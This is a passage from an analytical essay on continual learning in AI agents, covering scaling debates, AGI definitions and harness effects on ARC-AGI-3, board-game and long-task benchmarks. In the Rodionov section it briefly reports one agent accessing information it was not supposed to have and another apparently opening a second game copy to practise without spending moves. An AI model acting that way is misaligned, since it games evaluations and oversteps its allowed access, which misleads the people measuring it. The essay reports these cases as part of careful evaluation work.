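The third step is the weakest. Evolution may have given people general abilities, such as planning and keeping track of objects, that they reuse for algebra, even though it didn't prepare them for algebra in particular. Sutskever admits that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make part of the gap a matter of compute. He has ideas about the missing principle but won't discuss them, so nobody outside his company can test them.

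Ilya Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was now returning to an age of research, with bigger computers. He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. Many people took this to mean that scaling had stopped working. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he soon corrected them, writing that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Rising benchmark scores can't refute this claim, because he expects them too. A better test would be how quickly a system learns something new, compared with a person.

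Amodei agrees it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words, far more than any person sees, but he guesses that this doesn't matter. Because a model starts from random weights, he compares its training to something between human evolution and a human lifetime of learning. In-context learning is then closer to what people do on the job, and he thinks models are very good at it. He also recalls that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalized poorly, and that models began to generalize with GPT-2, which trained on text from across the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize better in the same way as its tasks become more varied.

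The comparison with evolution explains why training takes so much data, but not the alternating bugs, since that model had finished its training and still made a mistake no competent programmer would make twice. Longer time horizons suggest that agents now recover from such mistakes far more often, but they don't show whether the agents generalize better or have practised on more kinds of bug.

### Experience instead of human text

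In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating human-written text limits models because the text mostly contains what people already know. A system that only imitates has no way of discovering that people are wrong, whereas an agent can discover this by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over years, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of human ratings.

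Developers already follow part of this advice when they reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, because the model is learning from consequences. But this learning stops when the model is released, while the agents Silver and Sutton propose would keep learning.

Patel put a harsher version to Amodei, possibly paraphrasing Sutton. He argued that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and special environments to learn PowerPoint, so the companies must be scaling the wrong thing. This is much the same as Patel's December argument, and Amodei gave much the same answer about breadth. Amodei is less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Such tasks are also a problem for Silver and Sutton, because an agent can't learn much from consequences that take ten years to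 arrive.

### Models of the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, argues that systems need an internal model of how the physical world behaves, and that getting one may take more fundamental advances. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) connects his view with IntPhys 2, a test from Meta in which a model judges whether the events in a video are physically possible. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance.

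Khoja and Hiscott nevertheless expect ordinary engineering to raise these scores, because scores on related tests were rising quickly. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, against a human average of 88.9%. In another test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on visual puzzles when the puzzles were described in text. This suggests the models could reason about the puzzles but had trouble seeing them.

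The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made the more general criticism that language models don't build reliable models of what they deal with. ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of this because it puts a system into unfamiliar games where it must work out what its actions do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring of 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% in an OpenAI harness that improved its memory, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Astra also wrote its own software libraries while playing.

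Astra probably had to work out the rules of each game to do this, so the general claim that a language model can't form a usable model of an unfamiliar environment now looks wrong. LeCun's narrower point about physical intuition may still be right, since a game with fixed rules is much simpler than a video of falling objects.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced after Astra's release that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied, correctly, that Huang had given no evidence or definition. Forrester's analysts think the critics are also at fault, because they keep changing the standard for AGI. Several of the ten requirements for AGI that Marcus lists in a bet look to the analysts more like requirements for superintelligence. They do see one large gap in Astra's abilities, because its learning "dies with the run." Astra can work out a new game in an hour, but has to work it out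 again the next week.

### Learning as time saved

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, argue that when a computer can check the answers, the benefit of learning is the time it saves. A program with no knowledge of mathematics could find any proof by trying every possible one in turn, but this might take longer than the age of the universe.

They begin with an older result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff, who showed that there is a general solver whose running time satisfies

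T<sub>U</sub> ≤ 2<sup>ℓ</sup> × T<sub>A</sub>

T<sub>A</sub> is the time that the best specialized program for a task would take, ℓ is the length of that program in bits, and T<sub>U</sub> is the time the general solver takes. If the specialized program is 20 bits long, the general solver may need about a million times as long. If past experience already supplies half of the program, only 10 bits remain to find and the factor falls to about 1,000. Achille and Soatto prove a version of this for learning from data:

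log(speed-up) = I(h : D)

Here h is the solution, D is the training data and I is the amount of information they share. Each shared bit doubles the possible speed.

Achille and Soatto warn that a model with unlimited compute and no penalty for taking a long time can find every answer by brute force and learn nothing that helps with the next problem. They call such a model a savant. They would measure success per unit of time or compute, because accuracy could rise smoothly with model size while the models were only searching more.

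However, no developer has unlimited compute, and every company wants its models to answer quickly and cheaply, so there is always a reason for models to learn. The same paper gives a theoretical justification for the scaling trends in reasoning models. The theorem doesn't specify when the learning happens, so all the shared information could come from pretraining. The theorem does help make Patel's argument more precise. If a rule exists only in the heads of one company's staff, it shares almost no information with any training data, and a fixed model with no notes has to rediscover it every time. A page of notes could provide most of the missing information, if someone can write the rule down.

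### A score of zero

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, makes memory a requirement. It takes ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and tests AI systems with tasks like those that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling the subject of yesterday's conversation or formatting a balance sheet to a standard explained earlier in the week.

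An agent with a notes file could do both of those things. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated this and call such methods "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They argue that long context windows are inefficient and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience, and that looking things up in a database is no substitute for memory. Experiments can test the first objection because it is about performance, but the second is closer to a decision about which kinds of memory to count. In *Continual Learning*, Henning makes the same distinction as Han and colleagues between storing experiences and learning from them.

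Under equal weighting, a system could score 90% and still forget everything overnight. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether anyone could call such a system generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* itself recommends publishing all ten scores with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and uses averages in which strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another. The simplest is the geometric mean, here the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57, but its geometric mean is zero because one of its ten scores is zero.

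The geometric mean is too sensitive to be a good measure of progress. If a modest notes feature raised GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 10 out of 100 and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise from 57 to 58, but the geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 49, which would count as about halfway to AGI.

Henning thinks the zero makes forecasts of AGI worthless, because there is no trend to extrapolate. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, is much more optimistic. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix every weakness except memory storage. They think that needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, which took one new training method and plenty of compute.

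The scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Khoja and Hiscott's essay was republished with a new note, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast, but he gave no new scores.

### What a longer window would cost

If a model learns well within its context window, the obvious plan is to make the window long enough to hold a whole job. Amodei calls this an engineering problem rather than a research problem, and says nothing prevents longer windows from working.

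Longer context windows require much more computation and memory. With full attention, the standard design, a model compares every token with every earlier token, so reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons in each part of the network that does this. A window of one million tokens needs about 500 billion comparisons, and a window a thousand times longer needs a million times as many. The model also stores results for each token in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token, and this cache grows in proportion to the window.

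Amodei says that a million tokens can be days of human learning. Taking it as one working week gives a rough idea of what a job would need:

| Window | Experience it holds | Comparisons | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1 week | 1 | 1 |
| 26 million | 6 months | 676 | 26 |
| 1 billion | 19 years | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The last two columns are multiples of the first row. They overstate the rise in total cost, because the rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to length. Even so, holding a career in one window is not feasible for now, while holding six months looks feasible but expensive. If the compute cost of a fixed job falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, it would take just under five years to offset a 676-fold increase and ten years to offset a millionfold increase.

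The cache may be the harder limit. If a model stores 100 kilobytes per token, six months of experience would take up 2.6 terabytes of fast memory for a single user. Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure, points out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) that the cache soon outgrows the model's weights, and concludes that lasting knowledge has to move into the weights. Patel also told Amodei that people report worse results when context windows get very long. Amodei said this may be because developers train a model on shorter text than they later let it read.

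Developers can instead use **sparse attention**, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. If the limit is 4,000 comparisons per token, a billion tokens need 4 trillion, only eight times as many as full attention needs for a million tokens. But the model may skip a token that matters. Summaries save calculation and memory but can lose the reason for a decision, as Patel found. Retrieval leaves the material outside the window and fetches a few relevant pieces. This works well when it's clear what to look for, but an agent that has forgotten a past mistake may not search for it.

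*When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that notes of this kind will make "continual learning" quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without theoretical breakthroughs, because models are getting better at using them. In the discussion under another LessWrong post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, its author argues the opposite, that a model can only choose among hypotheses it can represent, and that what it would need to keep learning lies far outside that range, however large its context window. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts somewhat against this, but those games are short, whereas an expert's knowledge of a field builds up over years, with each new idea depending on earlier ones.

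### Which arguments also count against broad scaling

The case against relying on human text, the zero score for memory storage and the compute needed for long context windows count only against strict scaling alone. Broad scaling already includes reinforcement learning, which goes beyond imitation. It also allows a notes file, which is a form of memory unless one defines memory to exclude notes. More efficient kinds of attention avoid much of the compute that long windows would otherwise need. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), most of the field now treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, which is roughly what a supporter of broad scaling would hope.

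Achille and Soatto's warning applies in principle to both kinds of scaling, since a system can waste any amount of compute on search. It is a reason to measure how much compute a system uses as well as its accuracy, but it doesn't show that either kind of scaling will fail.

Patel's and Sutskever's arguments are more serious for the broad sense. If much of what people learn at work can't be put into words, longer windows and better notes won't capture it, and a model with fixed weights will start the same job without that knowledge every time. If models generalize badly because of how they learn, more reinforcement learning will add skills without making the next one easier to acquire. Silver and Sutton's call for agents that never stop learning belongs with these arguments, as does LeCun's view if physical understanding needs a new design. Greenblatt's reply is the most important to test,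 because if the gap with people is only a matter of degree, compute could close it.

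## The same model with and without memory and tools

Researchers can test how much a benchmark score depends on the harness by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the harness. Many recent experiments of this kind use ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models.

### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, and the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. In one game, the player copies a pattern by turning a bucket of paint the right way and then dipping it. Each game has at least six levels, and the later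 ones combine rules from the earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

The score for a level is

S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

where a is the number of moves the AI took and h is the human baseline. Matching the baseline gives 100%, taking twice as many moves gives 25%, and taking ten times as many gives 1%. Only moves count, so the AI can think or run code for as long as it likes. Later levels carry more weight, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on the easy levels can't make up for failing the hard ones.

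Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

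AI agents can lose points by using too many moves or by getting stuck on a level, and recent ones lose them mostly by getting stuck. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that plays by writing code. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, typically using 77% as many moves as the human baseline, but it scored only 59.4% overall because it failed the other 40. ARC Prize saw a similar pattern in other leading models, which play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. The score therefore mostly measures whether an AI can work out the rules.

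### Forgetting the plan after every move

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI staff looked at Sol's attempts and found two problems with ARC Prize's harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. In the paint game, a model might reason for a long time, conclude that one key turns the bucket and another dips it, plan five moves and make the first. At the next move it would see the board, its past moves and some brief notes, but not its earlier reasoning or the rest of the plan. It would have to work out the game again, which takes a lot of tokens, and it might reach a different answer.

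Something like this may have happened to GPT-5.5 a few months earlier. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect but kept going back to ideas from Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing what it saw into a theory. That may be true, but a theory is also hard to stick to if the harness deletes the reasoning behind it.

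The second problem was that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold no more than about 42 past boards. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) gives a human baseline of 578 moves for the longest level in the public games. A model that completed that level in that many moves would lose its record of the early ones long before it finished.

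OpenAI then ran Sol in a harness that retained its reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game again at each move. OpenAI published no score for either setting alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

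In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses: its standard one and a "provider adapter", which retains reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize reports these scores and costs (costs to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
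| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The standard harness already provides some memory. Its instructions tell the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes. Astra used this well, recording positions and plans in shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The table therefore compares two kinds of memory and has no scores for Astra without memory.

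Astra did much better with more reasoning when it had only its notes, but more reasoning made little difference when it had the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning switched off than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning effort.

In the bottom row, Astra unexpectedly scored twice as high in the standard harness with private reasoning off as it did at low effort. This could be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. It could also be because the standard harness keeps the model's visible replies but not its private reasoning. With private reasoning off, the model has to do any working in its reply, but at low effort it may do some of it in private and lose it.

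In the same row, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning off, when there should be little or no reasoning to retain. Much of that gain probably came from how the adapter handles the visible history.

The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Across 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast. Even the cheapest run, though, works out at about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

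At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

### Better model or better memory?

Together, the Sol and Astra results show roughly how much the model and its memory each contributed. All these scores are at maximum reasoning effort.

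| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% public, 7.8% semi-private | 38.3% public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% semi-private | 98.6% semi-private |

Better memory added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points on the semi-private games with the standard harness, the only fair comparison between models in the table. The change of model therefore seems to have mattered more than better memory, though both helped. But Astra may have benefited from its skill at taking notes as well as from better reasoning, so part of its advantage may be in memory.

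The two sets of games also differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which is harder. Its April report calls the public games easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy calls them harder. Sol did worse on the semi-private games. Under the policy, a system's scores on the two sets should be within 15 points of each other. Even with 15 points added, Sol's 38.3% would be below Astra's 62.7%, so Astra with notes probably beats Sol with the better memory.

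These results can't show whether memory helps a better model more, because Astra's score in the adapter is so close to the maximum that there was almost no room for a larger gain.

Many reports ignored these differences. OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9% score, and news outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison credits the model with all the improvement that came from changing the harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did this. Another comparison ranked Sol (38.3%) above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (30.2%), although Sol had played the public games and Opus 5 the semi-private ones.

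### Why ARC Prize publishes both scores

ARC Prize opposed special harnesses because it wanted to compare models under identical conditions. François Chollet, one of its founders, changed the rule slightly after seeing OpenAI's results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He admits that this may make comparisons unequal when companies have different settings, but thinks that is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost.

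ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness score compares models through the same simple interface, with each model deciding what to write down. The adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should need only the standard harness, and it does not call Astra AGI.

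There is a reasonable case for the stricter test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report published before the games came out, listed memory among the abilities they would require, so a harness that manages memory does part of the test for the model. But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier without having to write it down, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people.

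The distinction has become harder to follow since September. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from November 2026 of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't name the harness used. The score it lists for GPT-6 is the one obtained with the adapter, so the newer scores may also depend on the developers' own memory systems.

### Adding code

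By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, tested what happens when they can. They began with an ordinary programming agent, which could read and write files and run Python, and then added a log in which the harness recorded every move and the board that followed. The agent could search this log with code. They allowed at most 500 moves per public game and tried several combinations with GPT-5.5:

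| Log of past moves | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | All | 24.0% |
| Yes | Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Yes | Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Yes | Reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| Yes | All, including writing files | 41.2% |

The agent did no better with a complete record it could only read than with a full set of tools and no record. The large gain came from having both. A log can grow to more than 300,000 lines, far too many to read, but a short program can pick out every move that changed the score. A program can also test a theory by replaying past moves and comparing the predicted boards with the real ones.

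Once the agent had the log, its own notes added very little. When Fox and colleagues wiped its working files before every call, its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%, compared with a fall from 24.0% to 19.9% for the agent without a log. Starting compaction at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000 didn't lower the score of the agent with the log, but it did lower the score of the agent without one. This is some evidence that an agent doesn't need a context window large enough to hold its whole history, at least when the harness keeps an exact record and the agent can write programs to search it.

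The log helped most when the current board didn't reveal the rules. In a maze where the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In games where the board shows almost everything, both versions did well.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG. In a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code or take notes.

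An agent that can run code doesn't always need an elaborate method for using it. Rodionov compared four versions of one agent, all with a command line and Python. The simplest had to keep a written description of the game's rules. The most elaborate also had to build a working simulation of the game, simplify it repeatedly and check it by replaying every past move. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised scores by 18 to 32 points, while the best and worst versions for a given model and effort level differed by 5 to 14. GPT-5.5 did better with the written description alone than when it also had to maintain a simulation of its own design.

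Rodionov's most elaborate version scored about 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and even the simplest completed every public level at maximum effort. Sol had scored 13.3% on the same 25 games in the standard harness. But Rodionov allowed 1,500 moves per level, while ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human baseline. Sol also came out after the public games did, so it may have seen them in training. Rodionov tried to limit this by hiding the games' names and blocking the web. He was careful because an agent in an earlier harness had accessed information it wasn't supposed to have, and another had apparently opened a second copy of a game to practise without using up moves.

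Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* similarly reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level of 25 games when run in the company's agent software, which uses PRO-LONG's tools. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the official score as 30.16%, measured on the semi-private games at high rather than maximum effort. ARC Prize hasn't confirmed the 99.95% score. That score is plausible given what Rodionov achieved with Sol, but it is weak evidence of how the same software would do on games its developers couldn't see.

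### Harnesses that suit only some games

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust special harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set. Performance was extremely uneven. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, TR87, but on another, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

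That conclusion is too strong for this example. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the designers worked with, so the harness carried over to one unseen game and failed on another. The model may have contributed as much as the harness to the failure on BP35. PRO-LONG, from the same Duke group, averaged 97.4% on the public games with the later model Claude Fable 5, counting the better result where there were two attempts, so it must have scored at least 35% on BP35.

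Still, a high score with a special harness can reflect its designers' knowledge of the games. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves, which requires no intelligence from the model. OpenAI built retained reasoning and compaction for its ordinary products, and they contain no information about the games, so when they raise a score, the extra ability must come from the model. Search tools and Python are similarly general, but a long prompt about how to play grid games is not.

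For this reason, a low score in one harness is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Sol's 13.3% badly understated what the model could do. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator has to try several harnesses, including some with code, and even then a later harness may get a better result.

### What carries over to the next game

None of the ARC-AGI-3 results shows an agent improving from one game to the next. Fox and colleagues and Rodionov both gave the agent an empty workspace at the start of each game. The memory in these experiments helps an agent use what it learned on level two when it reaches level six, often within a few hours. The harness discards that memory before the next game.

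Fox and colleagues kept the log for longer in a second experiment, which used NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and one attempt can take more than 10,000 moves. The agent played five times in a row, and with the log it could search its earlier attempts. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got equally far would win. On the first attempt, the log made only a modest difference. After five attempts, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached 11.3% with it and 5.1% without.

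This is better evidence of learning from experience, since the weights stayed the same and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. But all five attempts used the same random seed, which in NetHack should produce the same dungeon. An agent could do better by looking up where the stairs were, or where a monster had killed it last time, without getting better at NetHack. To tell whether the agent had learned to play better, someone would have to test it in a new dungeon with its old log.

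## Whether agents improve with practice

An agent may score better on its fifth attempt because it has learned, because it was lucky, or because the task was easier. To isolate the effect of learning, researchers run the same agent through the same tasks twice. In one run it keeps its notes or history from task to task, and in the other the testers wipe them before each task. The difference between the two scores is the gain from experience.

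Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide that difference by the improvement that was still possible:

gain = (s<sub>kept</sub> − s<sub>wiped</sub>) / (s<sub>max</sub> − s<sub>wiped</sub>)

Here s is the average score and s<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score. An agent that scores 60 out of 100 with its memory wiped and 70 with its memory intact has a gain of 10/40, or 25%. A stronger agent that scores 90 either way has a gain of zero.

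### One board game, up to 30 times

Epoch AI built a benchmark called EBR-bench around Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which players explore a wilderness, mostly by playing cards. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign, has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Agents get the rules, a map and a way to look up cards, and they can keep notes. Epoch tells them that only the last few playthroughs count, so they can use the earlier ones to experiment.

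Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives one experienced player reached. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than models from 2025, but only because they started at a higher level.

The agents never learned to avoid damage. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, so gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day.

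The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Epoch counts 32 broad types of deck, yet every model used a single type for at least half of its practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice games as quickly as it could to get to the ones that counted.

Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so these models would probably have gained little from better notes of their own. A later guide, which recommended a specific deck and gave step-by-step instructions, helped more.

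Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, describes a "learning score", which is an agent's best result in the last two games of a ten-game run minus its best result in a run of only two games. In July the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero, but that finding is now out of date. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three.

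Five objectives is almost a quarter of the total, so at least one current agent improves substantially with practice. The smaller gains are less certain, because changing when the harness compacts the agent's history can move some models' scores by one to three objectives. Epoch also tried runs of 18 games but dropped them because the extra games had little effect. An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. The audit recommended making agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted.

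GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped for a different reason. It exploited a card that lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue management and travel. The best human tester had used the same trick, but earlier models had played the card without realizing its potential. Epoch, which banned the card in September 2026, doesn't say whether Astra worked out the trick over several games or saw it at the outset. Agents can look up cards before they play, so it could have seen the trick before its first game. Astra's jump is therefore not evidence of learning from practice. Comparing two-game and ten-game runs with the card allowed would help show whether practice played a part.

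### Better players from the start

Epoch has also tested models on Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty, with Astra winning 98%. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

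This comparison between models shows that newer models are better at the game when they are released, but not that any of them improves by playing. Some of their skill may come from reading about the game, which is nearly ten years old. To check this, the researchers also used a sequel from 2026, and Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, but the result makes it unlikely that the models were relying only on what they had read.

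Six months of new models therefore brought a much larger improvement than any Epoch has measured from practice in Earthborne Rangers. This is some evidence that scaling will make learning on the job unnecessary, at least for skills that a developer can improve before release.

### Twelve hours on one task

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests a different kind of practice. It has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and formal mathematics, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. The agent can submit its work to a hidden judge any number of times, with short waits between submissions, and use the feedback to improve the work. People who recorded their effort spent an average of 57 hours per task.

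Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far follows a smooth curve, called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (t<sub>mid</sub>/t)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time spent on the task, S<sub>max</sub> is the score the curve levels off at, and t<sub>mid</sub> is the time to reach half that score. A higher β means the improvement happens over a narrower range of times. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. Solving the formula for those three points gives an S<sub>max</sub> of about 54, a t<sub>mid</sub> of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. With these values, the formula predicts a score of 51.3 at 12 hours, which is what Opus 4.8 scored. It also predicts that another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points.

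ByteDance explains the curve by treating a task as a network of parts, in which each solved part helps to solve its neighbours. If x is the share already solved, progress is proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow again at the end because little remains. The formula uses the logarithm of time because ByteDance assumes that each further step in difficulty multiplies the searching needed. The explanation is plausible, but the curve fits only slightly better than three other S-shaped curves, with an error of 0.390 points against 0.398 to 0.404. Progress on individual tasks also doesn't follow the curve, but has long plateaus and sudden jumps.

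An agent's best score so far can never fall, and it would rise even if the agent learned nothing and kept trying at random. ByteDance tested for this effect on 17 tasks by giving Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs with nothing carried over. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1. Experience therefore added 6.9 points, but part of that gain must come from keeping a half-finished program, which helps even an agent that has learned nothing from writing it.

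ByteDance's *EdgeBench* also finds that newer models improve faster within a task. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, the number of points gained in two hours rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the fitted trend doubles roughly every three months. Newer models weren't just submitting more often, since a larger share of their submissions were improvements. They may still have started with more relevant knowledge, because two models can make equally poor first attempts when only one knows what to try next.

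### What agents keep and what they find again

To improve with practice, an agent has to record a lesson, retrieve it at the right moment and apply it correctly, and each step can fail. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates retrieval from learning, as do Han and colleagues.

*Continual Learning Bench* gives agents sequences of tasks that share a hidden pattern. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and loses points for each query it makes. The database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, and an agent that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables change and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

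Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best gain across six such domains, 25.4%, with its whole history left in the context window. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% in the same way, at a cost of $18.40 a run. It gained only 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, and each run cost $62.80. With Mem0, another dedicated memory system, it gained 20.2% for about the same money as plain history, so Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain history beats such systems is a little too strong. Keeping everything is also practical here because each sequence has only tens of tasks, whereas an agent with months of history would have to select what to keep.

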